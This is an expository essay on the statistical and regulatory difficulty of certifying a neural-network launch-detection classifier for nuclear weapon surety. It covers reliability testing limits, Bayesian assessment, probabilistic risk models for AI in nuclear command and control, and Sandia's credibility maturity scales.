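Before starting, the examiner has to fix the number of trials and the number of errors allowed. If the examiner stops at three million trials when there are no errors but continues to 4.7 million when there is one, a classifier whose error rate is exactly at the limit has about a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%. Good components can also fail the test. A classifier with one-tenth of the permitted error rate would make at least one error in three million trials about a quarter of the time.

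Finding enough test images is harder than processing them. Running three billion images through a network this small takes roughly 10^15 multiplications, which one modern graphics processor can finish in less than a day. The examiner also has to bound missed launches and false alarms separately. If one image in ten million shows a launch, a classifier that never flags anything has an overall error rate of one in ten million, which is well within a limit of one in a million even though it misses every launch. To show that a classifier misses fewer than one launch in a million, the examiner needs images of three million different launches. If satellites recorded 1,000 launches a year, collecting these images would take 3,000 years.

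Images without a launch are plentiful, but the number needed for testing depends on whether a probability of one in a billion applies to each image or to a longer period. Suppose the sensor delivers one image per second. One false alarm per million images would mean one about every 12 days, and one per billion images would mean one about every 32 years. The surety limit of one in a billion covers a weapon's whole lifetime. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm that low for 30 years would require an error rate of about 10^−18 per image. Confirming that rate would take about 3 × 10^18 images, or 90 years of testing at a billion images a second.

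### What has to be true of the tests

The bound holds only if the trials are independent, each kind of image appears as often in the test as in real use, and the classifier stays the same. The last condition is the easiest to meet, because engineers can freeze the weights. If they retrain the classifier, the trial count restarts at zero and they need new test images, because a classifier that has learned from the old ones will probably do better on them than on others.

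In software engineering, an operational profile gives the probability of each input in real use. An archive of peacetime images gives a reasonable profile for false alarms, at least until someone replaces the sensor. No archive shows a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to add simulated images to test for missed launches.

Testing on simulated images breaks the condition about real use, and more tests do not fix it. Suppose that 1% of the launches in a real attack would look unlike anything the simulator produces, and that the classifier might miss all of them. Three billion perfect results on simulated images would then show only that the miss rate is at most about 1%, and three hundred would show nearly as much. The examiner might not know whether the share of unfamiliar launches was 1% or 10%.

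Tests may also not be independent because simulated images share errors or because frames from a single real launch are nearly identical. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model the effect of such dependence using x, the chance of failure on any one test, and λ, the chance that one failure follows another. The tests are independent when λ equals x. If λ equals 1, every test repeats the first result, so a system passes the whole series with probability 1 − x. A system that fails one time in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many were run.

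Real tests are rarely that bad, but even a small suspicion of correlation can make further successes reduce confidence. Salako and Zhao considered assessors who thought there was a 5% chance that successive results were positively correlated. As clean results accumulated, the assessors' worst-case confidence in the system rose, peaked, and then fell toward zero. After enough successes, tests that are all easy in the same way explain the record better than a system that almost never fails. An examiner with three billion clean results from one simulator should probably check the simulator before running more tests on it.

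### Why testing runs out

Engineers had this argument about ordinary software long before anyone proposed neural networks for nuclear systems. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the computer would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli listed arming nuclear warheads among the uses that worried them.

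They examined two ways around the problem. One was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Using data on six small programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that mattered would take at least 45,000 years. The other was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. If engineers can't assume independence, they have to measure joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard. Three classifiers trained on the same launch images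 would probably also fail together more often than independence would predict.

Butler and Finelli did allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs so rarely that engineers can test them much faster than they would run in use. The testing time then becomes manageable. For a system that receives one input a month, testing would take 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. Launches are fairly rare and the classifier is fast, so it might qualify if the images existed. But Butler and Finelli also warned that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

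Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion by a different route. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. For an assessor who starts with no opinion, the probability that a program will run for a further time t, after running without failure for a time t₀, is

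t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To show an even chance of it running for the next billion hours, testers would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

Some industries have responded by setting lower reliability targets for their software, which tests can confirm. Littlewood and Strigini reported that guidelines for Britain's nuclear power industry bar assessors from assuming a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. At the Sizewell B power station, according to Salako and Zhao, the target was one failure in 1,000 demands for the software-based protection system and one in 10,000 for a separate hardwired system. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence research laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that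 engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

### Using evidence from before the tests

The usual reply to the 1993 papers is that an assessor seldom begins testing with no evidence about the software. It may have run well elsewhere, an expert may have analysed its code, or its developers may have a good record. A prior belief based on such evidence can reduce the number of tests needed, but the reduction depends heavily on how strong the belief is.

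Take an assessor who thinks there is a probability θ that a component never fails at all. To be cautious, the assessor assumes that if it does fail, its failure rate is only just above the limit b, where testing is least likely to expose it. After n clean trials, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the component is flawless:

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n)

If the limit is one in a million and the prior belief θ is 90%, reaching 95% confidence takes about 750,000 trials, a quarter of the usual number. If θ is 50%, it takes 2.9 million, so the prior belief barely reduces the number of trials needed.

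A reviewer could justify a θ well above 90% for the ten-line arming check by reading the code. The review supplies the belief that makes a short test convincing. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that an image classifier never makes mistakes, and its first error would disprove that claim.

Developers could instead cite their record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, an assessor with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successful classifiers would give the sixth only a 6/7 chance of success, or about 86%, and even then only if it is the same kind of product as the first five.

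*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a more careful method. The assessor states only how likely the failure rate is to fall within each of a few broad ranges, and the method then finds the most pessimistic probability distribution that fits those statements. In one example, the goal is a 99% probability that the software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. Salako and Muhammad compare an assessor who considers every failure rate equally likely with a cautious one who gives probabilities for only three ranges, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000.

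| Failures seen | Demands needed, all rates equally likely | Demands needed, three ranges only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

The two assessors hold compatible beliefs, but if no tests fail, one needs ten times as many tests as the other. That assessor needs the extra tests because they don't claim to know more than the evidence supports. If the middle range extended above roughly two in 10,000, a single failure would rule out the claim, however many successes followed. To recover from a failure, the assessor needs good evidence from before the tests that the software is very reliable but not perfect. A developer might have such evidence for a mature product, but it is hard to see where it would come from for a newly trained launch classifier.

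### Estimating reliability cell by cell

These methods use only a record of successes and failures, so they would work equally well on components that involve no machine learning. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed a method for trained classifiers, with part of their funding from Britain's defence laboratory. It uses the fact that a tester can make many slightly altered copies of one labelled image without labelling each copy.

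They begin by finding the smallest distance between any two examples with different labels. They then divide the space of possible inputs into cells smaller than that distance, so that everything in a cell should have the same correct label. From the data, they estimate the operational profile, which here means the probability Op that the next input lands in each cell. Next they feed the classifier random inputs from each cell and record the fraction it gets wrong, λ. The estimated probability of a misclassification is the sum over all the cells:

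Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + Op₃λ₃ + …

Errors in a cell that comes up often therefore count for more than errors in a rare one. The uncertainty in each estimate carries through to an upper bound on the total.

Dong and colleagues first tried this on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The classifier got 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong, while their method estimated an error rate of 0.49%, with a 97.5% upper bound only slightly higher. On a second dataset, which was sparser, the test error was 8% and the estimate was 0.83%. On a third, which was denser, the test error was 0.79% and the estimate was 0.52%.

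In all three cases the new estimate is lower than the ordinary test error, by a factor of almost ten where data were sparse. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input seldom change the answer. The estimates may also be lower because many cells contain no labelled data, and for those the method treats the classifier's own majority answer as correct. A classifier that was wrong throughout such a cell would get a perfect score there. Dong and colleagues recognize this danger and assume that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell.

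Images need further shortcuts, because even if each of the launch classifier's 4,096 pixels could only be bright or dark, there would be about 10^1233 cells. Dong and colleagues use a second neural network to compress each image to between 8 and 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test only a random sample of cells. They applied this to standard image collections, a simulated underwater vehicle and a real wheeled robot that recognizes traffic signs. Training the robot's model to resist small disturbances cut its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81 and worsened its estimated reliability, so an examiner who looked only at robustness would have preferred the worse model.

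The method depends on seven assumptions, including that the data reflect real use, that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, and that the estimates for different cells are independent. Dong and colleagues call the independence assumption hard to justify in practice, and say that data often fail to reflect real use because developers collect balanced training sets. For a launch classifier, the operational profile is the worst problem. A profile built from peacetime images would give an attack almost no weight, so the classifier could miss every missile without much effect on the total. Engineers could estimate the miss rate separately, but they would have to invent the profile of an attack. The best error rate on the simple squares, about one in 200, is also roughly 5,000 times higher than one in a million.

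### DARPA's search for guarantees

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has been looking for stronger assurance than sampling can provide. Its 2024 program announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, stated that methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can and cannot do "do not currently exist". The program's hypothesis is that mathematics, combined with better measurement, can supply them. One group of teams works on theory, and another tests the theory on open models. The program's web page, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, compares current evaluations to quizzes for people and says that a model may answer differently if someone merely rewords a question.

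DARPA planned the work in two phases of 18 months each. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) lists a May 15, 2025 contract with the research institute SRI International. That December, Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced a $3.7 million contract to build an evaluation framework.

For individual problems, DARPA aims to predict a model's test result to within 5%. That would be progress for chatbots and image generators, whose performance on new tasks is often hard to predict, but it would not help much with surety. If the prediction concerns accuracy, a 5% margin cannot distinguish a classifier that errs once in a hundred images from one that errs once in a million. The program also focuses on generative AI, so its results might not apply directly to a small launch detector. A proof about how a model generalizes could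 still be valuable, because it might justify the kind of prior belief that reduces testing.

### Error rates for a warning aid and for a critical function

If the classifier only advises officers who also have radar and the raw images, its limits can be much looser. If the officers can cope with one false alarm a week, then by the same 3/n reasoning, three weeks without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the average rate is below that limit. A sensible examiner would still test in every season. If the officers can also accept one missed launch in a thousand, detecting all 3,000 launches in a set of recordings would support that figure, at least for launches like those in the set.

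These limits are invented, and choosing real ones would take some care. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate the difficulty with an alarm system, whose effect on safety depends on the balance of false and missed alarms, how it presents alarms, and the operators' training. Assessing a replacement is fairly easy only if it behaves almost exactly like the old system. Dong and colleagues suggest average human performance as a benchmark for many learned systems. For launch warning, that could mean comparing the classifier with trained analysts on the same images.

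The requirements change once the output can affect a critical function, and they depend on how designers connect it. If "launch detected" became a fourth condition in the ten-line check, a false alarm could not permit arming by itself, and a missed launch would affect the weapon's reliability but not its safety. If "launch detected" replaced the authorization instead, every false alarm would supply part of a critical signal. The software rules contain no rate to apply, so an examiner who used the weapon's lifetime limit would again need 3 × 10^18 images.

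Between these extremes, the acceptable rate depends on how likely a false alarm is to lead to a launch, which image tests cannot measure, however many images they use.

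## Risk models for AI in nuclear command

The chance that a false alarm leads to a launch depends on what other machines and people do after the alarm, so estimating it requires looking at the whole warning system. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies propose that governments estimate this chance and keep it below a fixed ceiling. They published the proposal three weeks after the American and Chinese leaders jointly affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

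Saltini and Pan consider a promise to keep a human in the loop insufficient. A person can make the final decision and still launch by mistake if an AI system has reported a threat that doesn't exist, or if an error has spread unnoticed from one system to the next. The promise also doesn't specify how much risk remains once a human is involved. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), the lack of a shared understanding of terms like "human-in-the-loop" still hinders the development of norms and standards.

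Saltini and Pan would start from a broad goal, that AI in nuclear command and control should not increase the risk of nuclear weapon use. Countries would then agree on a numerical ceiling, such as an accidental launch risk below one in ten million per year. To check whether a particular combination of AI, other systems and people stays below the ceiling, each country would use probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the chains of events that could lead to an accident and combines their probabilities. A country that exceeded the ceiling would have to remove its riskiest uses of AI or strengthen its safeguards.

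A ceiling like this would cover a case that the four surety standards seem to miss. If a president ordered a launch because of a false alarm, the order would come from competent authority and the crews would be right to obey it. The launch would violate none of the standards, but Saltini and Pan would count it as accidental.

The figure is only an example, though it is in line with existing limits. If a country has 3,000 warheads, each with a 30-year life and each exactly at the surety limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of premature detonation in normal conditions over that life, the chance of such a detonation somewhere in the stockpile is one in ten million per year. The practice of setting such limits is old. The Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks* describes a 1957 Sandia report on acceptable probabilities of a premature nuclear explosion.

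### The model in reactor regulation

Saltini and Pan take their approach from civilian nuclear power. At first, American regulators mostly prescribed equipment, requiring several backup systems against certain foreseeable accidents without explicitly considering how likely each accident was. That began to change with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment.

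The study's analysts used event trees and fault trees, two kinds of diagram that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines in its glossary. An event tree starts with one thing going wrong and works forward through the possible outcomes, branching wherever a safeguard might succeed or fail. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backward to its causes. Analysts put a probability on each branch and combine the probabilities into an overall figure.

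Once regulators can estimate the overall risk, they can set a limit on it and let the operator decide how to stay within it, an approach called performance-based regulation. In the NRC's example, a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, but either a ripcord or an automatic device may open it. The approach proved useful when companies designed reactors so different from older ones that many prescribed safety features no longer applied. Saltini and Pan expect AI to cause the same problem because it changes quickly and each country will use it differently.

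Their model for the ceiling is a 1986 benchmark, under which a reactor accident should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of reactor operation. In a later staff paper, the NRC (1998) described the benchmark as a guideline that the commission had proposed "for further study". Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, noted that the 1986 policy was not a regulation, although it influenced several regulatory decisions. NRC staff also struggled to define a "large release" and in 1993 suggested giving up the attempt. Governments would have similar trouble agreeing on what counts as an accidental launch.

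The 1975 study met with doubts from the start. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, one official responded to the proposal by asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The NRC's short history, *Reactor Safety Study*, says that limited data made the calculations uncertain, but that the executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with a confidence that hid this uncertainty. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but, according to the NRC, called some of the calculations "indefensible".

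Lewis later said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that his committee had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had "greatly understated the uncertainty". The electricity industry's research institute was less worried. According to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the results could be too optimistic by a factor of less than four at most, and are most likely pessimistic. If an estimate of launch risk were well below the permitted ceiling, an error of that size could still leave the true risk under it, but the errors in a model of nuclear command could be much larger.

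### An event tree with invented numbers

Saltini and Pan describe an event tree for nuclear warning but do not quantify it. The tree begins when an AI system "hallucinates" threat data, meaning it confidently reports something that is not there. Redundant systems may correct the data automatically. If they don't, human operators may catch the error by checking the source data from the early-warning system. If the operators miss it, the false report goes up the chain of command and staff prepare recommendations for a strike.

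The numbers in the following example are all invented. So is its last safeguard, a group of senior officials who may decide to wait for more evidence. Suppose the launch-flagging classifier raises a serious false alarm once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year, and that the backup system, the operators and the officials each fail to stop a false alarm once in 100 times. If they fail independently of each other, the expected number of mistaken launches per year is

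0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

which is one in ten million, exactly at the ceiling.

This calculation gives an examiner a permitted error rate for the classifier, which the software rules lack. With these safeguards, the classifier is allowed one false alarm every ten years. By the 3/n rule, 30 years' worth of images without a false alarm would support that rate with 95% confidence, if the images are representative. That is a lot of images, but far fewer than the weapon's lifetime limit would require.

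The tree also makes the safeguards easier to test. Testers would have to present the whole chain, including operators and officials, with about three million false alarms to show directly that it lets through fewer than one in a million. They need only about 300 trials of each safeguard with no failures, or 900 in all, to show that each fails less than once in 100 times. Risk assessment is attractive for accidents too rare to observe because it breaks them down into events that people can observe.

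A real assessment would be harder to pass because Saltini and Pan apply the ceiling to the total risk from all initiating events. This one chain already reaches the ceiling, which leaves no room for a radar fault, an enemy spoofing the sensors, or a training tape in the wrong computer. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states were exactly at the ceiling, the world's total risk would be nearly one in a million per year.

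The ceiling also covers only the "never" half of surety. A safeguard that rejects false alarms will sometimes reject genuine warnings. If the backup system, the operators and the officials each dismissed 1% of them, about 3% would never lead to a response. Adding a fourth safeguard would lower the risk of accidental launch and raise that percentage, so a government would probably need a second limit for missed attacks.

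### Safeguards that fail together

The multiplication is valid only if one safeguard's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose instead that in a tenth of the cases where the backup system fails, whatever misled it also misleads the operators. In the other nine-tenths, the operators still fail once in 100 times. Their chance of failing after the backup system has failed is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

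instead of 0.01, and the risk of a mistaken launch rises about elevenfold.

| Stage the false alarm reaches | Yearly chance, independent failures | Yearly chance, partly shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier raises it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| The backup system fails to correct it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The operators fail to catch it | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 9,200 |
| The officials act on it | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 920,000 |

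The classifier would have to raise no more than one false alarm in about 109 years to bring the risk back under the ceiling. If the shared cause also misled the officials, the risk would be about one in 10,000 per year, a thousand times the ceiling. In the worst case, all three safeguards always fail together, so having three is no better than having one, and the risk is one in 1,000 per year.

Testing each safeguard separately could miss a link between their failures. Operators might be more likely to overlook the false alarms that the backup system also misses, yet still overlook one false alarm in 100 overall, as long as they did slightly better on the alarms that the backup system catches. Revealing the link would take a very large number of trials of the safeguards together.

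In a warning system, the classifier and the backup system are likely to share some failures. If both learned from the same simulated launches, they would probably make some of the same mistakes. They might also be versions of the same model, or come from a supplier that trains all its models the same way. Even if they were unrelated, they might take their data from the same satellite.

The operators' judgment depends partly on how much they trust the machines. An operator who has seen the classifier proved right hundreds of times may check its next alarm less carefully, and an alarm that a backup system has let through will look even more convincing. The officials then hear that two systems and a trained crew agree. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI across the nuclear enterprise may create false confidence in the information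 that leaders receive. An international crisis could worsen every branch at once, since everyone would be tired, short of time and already expecting an attack.

Newer research on AI risk models has run into the same difficulty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts. It focused on catastrophic misuse of AI, such as cyberattacks, and on some cases of lost control, but did not cover nuclear command. It found that most current models are built on the assumption that their parameters are independent, which is "rarely justified". Modelers make this assumption partly because accounting for correlations takes so much work. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten parameters has 45.

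A Bayesian network, one of the methods compared, can represent these connections. For the operators in the example, it would store two probabilities of failure, 0.109 if the backup system has failed and about 0.009 if it has not. But the number of entries grows quickly with the number of causes. An event with ten possible yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 rows, all of which somebody has to fill in. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot represent feedback loops, such as two countries reacting to each other's alerts.

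Reactor engineers had to deal with shared failures from the beginning. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) has an appendix on bounding what it calls common mode failures. Engineers can also make safeguards less likely to fail together by making them as different as possible. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that experts on AI in power plants favoured this approach for high-stakes decisions, for example by having rule-based software or a physics model check the AI's output. For launch warning, the backup could be a radar running conventional software that reviewers can read. That would help if the AI misread unfamiliar images, but not if a training tape fed realistic data to both systems.

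### Where the probabilities would come from

Engineers can estimate the classifier's false alarm rate from tests, and perhaps the backup system's too. They could estimate the operators' rate from exercises if the operators did not know the alarm was false. The officials' rate is the hardest to estimate, because no exercise makes a president believe that missiles are on the way.

Researchers have collected about 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, none of which did. Even if each had independently tested the last safeguard, which is far from true, the 3/n rule would show only that the safeguard fails less than 5% of the time. That upper limit is five times the figure in the example.

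Analysts usually fill such gaps by asking experts, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) shows how difficult this could be. The forecasting exercise it describes was useful mainly because it revealed "profound disagreements" about the most likely paths to escalation and, to a lesser extent, about whether anyone could control a war after the first nuclear use. Averaging experts' probabilities for the events in a risk model doesn't help much if they disagree about how those events connect.

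Jackson and colleagues add that experts struggle to give informed estimates when they have no data to calibrate against. Because suitable experts are scarce, some researchers have tried using language models in their place. Jackson and colleagues consider this promising but potentially circular, since the models making the estimates would resemble the systems being assessed.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why AI systems lack the usual engineering data on failure rates. An analyst can break a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. A neural network doesn't divide into parts with their own failure rates, and developers may change how it behaves with each new release. Some of these concerns are about general-purpose systems that can act on their own, and apply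 less to a small classifier with frozen weights. An analyst could treat that classifier as a single component in the risk model, with a failure rate from testing.

Because precise figures are unavailable, Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors choose broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. This avoids false precision, but multiplying wide bands together produces an even wider one. If each safeguard in the example fails between once in 30 and once in 300 times, the yearly risk of a mistaken launch could be anywhere from one in 270,000 to one in 270 million, even with independent failures and an exactly correct false alarm rate. The ceiling falls in the middle of that range, so an examiner could not tell whether the system meets it.

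A deeper problem, according to Jackson and colleagues, is that nobody can check the predictions of AI risk models against outcomes, as analysts can check a flood model against records of floods, because the catastrophes the models describe have not happened. The models also include only the scenarios that someone thought of. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods may therefore give a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help in deciding which safeguard to improve first. It can also show that a system is too dangerous, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough to meet a ceiling on launch risk.

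Analysts can partly address the weaknesses of a risk model by varying each input to see whether the conclusion changes, or by having several teams build separate models and comparing the results. Two models might give different estimates of the total risk but show that the same change would reduce it most. For launch warning, that shared result could justify choosing one design over another.

### Concessions, replies and a later framework

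Saltini and Pan anticipate much of this. They acknowledge that probabilistic risk assessment is weak on human and organizational factors, which make up most of the safeguards in their tree. They note that civilian regulators have kept some prescriptive rules because they cannot always define objective performance criteria. They also want nuclear command to keep "defense-in-depth", layering safety systems that are very unlikely to fail at the same time. Early regulators relied on it exclusively, which Saltini and Pan consider suboptimal without risk estimates to guide it.

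Saltini and Pan concede that countries may find it infeasible to quantify the risk with confidence, or may quantify it and decide that even the lowest achievable figure is unacceptable. They think the effort would be worthwhile in either case, because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate. They seem partly right. A failed attempt would show that nobody knows how large the risk is with a human in the loop, but not that the human makes little difference. It would also leave the examiner without a test.

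The National Institute for Deterrence Studies discussed the proposal in an episode of its podcast, *AI in NC3*. The hosts considered human factors, possible benefits for deterrence, US-China relations and the comparison with civilian nuclear power. Martin Hellman examines a broader form of the idea in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter on the risk that nuclear deterrence will fail. He argues that the method can reveal paths to nuclear use that might otherwise be missed, but he sees "significant challenges" in transferring it from engineering and calls for much more research.

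Verification would be another obstacle. Saltini and Pan want Washington and Beijing to agree on numerical objectives first and then involve other countries, partly because restrictions on an intangible technology like AI are hard to verify. But a risk estimate is not much easier to verify, because a government would have to reveal how its warning system works and where it is weakest to prove its figure. Lin's objection to agreements that restrict AI therefore applies to the ceiling too. The ceiling might work better as a standard that each country applies to itself.

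*Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) describes a framework for assessing risk that began in Saltini's 2023 report for the European Leadership Network. In this framework, three variables together determine the risk: the technical attributes of the model, its role within or next to nuclear command, and the amount of human control and redundancy around it. A risk assessment would combine them to quantify the danger and set thresholds. The 2025 brief contains no formula for doing this, and recommends that the European Union commission research to identify high-risk uses.

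One of Saltini's examples, an opaque vision model in an early-warning system, is very close to the launch-flagging classifier. The model would be high-risk if it had no verification or redundancy and was vulnerable to hallucinations and cyberattacks. The same kind of model could be beneficial if engineers had largely dealt with those weaknesses and other systems could do its job. An examiner could tell from this example whether each design change raises or lowers the risk, but not by how much.

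The brief also sets a stricter standard than the 2024 proposal. Saltini writes that a failure of AI "should never result in catastrophic consequences", whereas a ceiling of one in ten million permits a catastrophe if it is improbable enough. An examiner could apply the stricter standard without estimating probabilities, by assuming that the classifier gives the worst possible output and checking whether the rest of the system still prevents a launch. If the remaining safeguards were conventional software, reviewers could establish much of this by reading code, but they could not assess the operators and officials that way.

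## Maturity scales and a mock licensing review

Even when nobody can estimate a failure rate with confidence, an examiner can check how thoroughly the engineers looked for failures. Engineers at Sandia have judged their computer simulations this way for years, partly because they cannot test some of the conditions a weapon must withstand. They use a maturity scale, a table that grades the evidence for a model by level of completeness under several headings. Sandia's researchers have been adapting their scale to machine learning, and in 2025 they helped test a newer scale in a mock reactor safety review.

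### Sandia's scale for simulations

In *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007) set out the scale that the later work builds on. In their experience, an analysis of a high-consequence system can withstand harsh scrutiny only if its developers have formally assessed several kinds of evidence. They rejected colleagues' arguments that one simulation was better than another because it included more detailed physics, or that a simulation was trustworthy because a particular scientist had run it.

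The Predictive Capability Maturity Model is for programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat or stress vary through space and time. One example would be a simulation of a fire heating the parts of a warhead. Assessors give the simulation a level from 0 to 3 on each of six elements. Level 0 relies on personal judgment and suits early studies where little is at stake. Level 1 is for supporting a design, level 2 is for helping to qualify a high-consequence system, and level 3 is for high-consequence decisions based on the simulation itself, including certification.

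| Element | What level 3 requires, in brief |
|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | The model shows every component as built, including gaps and fasteners |
| Physics and material model fidelity | All parts of the model come from physics, with little adjustment to fit data |
| Code verification | Testers have checked all important algorithms against problems with known solutions |
| Solution verification | Numerical errors are small in all important results, and independent analysts have reproduced the key simulations |
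| Model validation | Predictions have been compared with experiments very similar to the real application, many of them made before the analysts saw the results |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | Analysts treat natural variation separately from lack of knowledge and make no significant assumptions |

Level 3 also requires an independent peer review of every element, either by the customer or by people outside the organization that ran the simulation.

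In code verification, testers look for mistakes in a program by giving it problems whose exact answers they know. A simulation divides an object into small cells, and theory predicts how quickly the error should shrink as the cells do. Suppose halving the cell size should cut the error to a quarter. If the program is wrong by 0.8 degrees with two-centimetre cells and by 0.2 degrees with one-centimetre cells, it passes. If the error falls only to 0.4 degrees, the program probably contains a mistake, even though both answers may look reasonable. In solution verification, analysts estimate the numerical error that remains in the simulation they care about, for which nobody knows the exact answer.

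The scores for validation and uncertainty quantification can be at most two levels above the lower of the two verification scores. For example, a simulation at level 0 in solution verification cannot reach level 3 in validation, however many experiments it matches. Without this cap, a simulation might get credit for matching an experiment only because a mistake in the code cancelled a mistake in the physics.

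Oberkampf and colleagues stress that the levels grade the work behind a simulation, not its accuracy. In their example, analysts who had ignored uncertainty study how variation in weld strength affects a component, and their score for uncertainty quantification rises from 0 to 1. The predictions are no more accurate, but the person relying on them now has some idea of how far off they could be.

They also advise against averaging the six scores, which they compare to calculating a chain's strength by averaging the strengths of its links. Because managers tend to demand a single figure anyway, they recommend always reporting the lowest and highest scores next to the average.

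People who know the project well assign the scores, and sometimes its manager assigns all of them. This is weaker than the Air Force's independent cross-check of software, although the outside review at level 3 partly compensates. In *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, Hills, Witkowski and colleagues call the scale an expert elicitation tool, or a structured way to gather specialists' judgments. They say Sandia has used it mainly for physics simulations that support nuclear weapons work.

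### Adapting the scale to machine learning

The launch-flagging classifier would do badly on the original scale. Oberkampf and colleagues put any "fully empirical" model, one that consists entirely of statistical fits to data, at level 0 for physics fidelity, so more testing would not change that score.

By 2021, Sandia National Laboratories was applying the scale's approach to learned components in weapons work. Its *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021) describes a project on stockpile surveillance, the regular checking of weapons for signs of trouble. The team worked with classifiers trained on signals that engineers record when they operate a part without destroying it. Such tests are expensive, so the team wanted to separate the noise that no model can remove from the uncertainty that more data or a better model would reduce, and spend its test budget on the latter.

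The presentation *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, May 2024) revises all six elements for machine learning. Acquesta keeps validation and uncertainty quantification, and considers existing research on both readily transferable. Data representation seems to replace geometric fidelity, since a learned model can only be as credible as its training data. Physics fidelity apparently becomes "domain aware", because the principles a learned model should respect are not always physical. Code verification and solution verification merge into one element, code/solution evaluation. Explainability is new, and Acquesta wants assessors to grade how mature the explanation methods are.

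Acquesta lists code/solution evaluation among the hardest elements to define. Verification establishes that a program solves its equations correctly, but a learned model doesn't start with equations. The cell-size test works because theory predicts how fast the error should shrink. The best-known theoretical result for neural networks, the universal approximation theorem, guarantees that a large enough network with suitable weights can approximate practically any continuous function, but not that training will find those weights. Training can get stuck at weights that are better than all nearby alternatives but worse than others farther away.

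This difficulty could block certification even if the other evidence were excellent. If the machine-learning version keeps the original's cap, a classifier at level 0 in code/solution evaluation could not score above level 2 in validation or uncertainty quantification, one level short of what a certification decision requires.

Acquesta's main example is a hybrid model of an epidemic. Standard equations describe how people move between groups such as the infected and the recovered, and a neural network learns a correction for whatever the equations leave out:

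rate of change = known equations + learned correction

Reviewers can check the known equations in the usual way. The correction can make the model more realistic, but it adds uncertainties about the network's weights, architecture and training. Acquesta thinks scientific models of this kind are the most natural place to start, because they are closest to the simulations Sandia already knows how to assess. The launch classifier belongs to a separate class that Acquesta calls sensor-driven, and it has no known equations to check.

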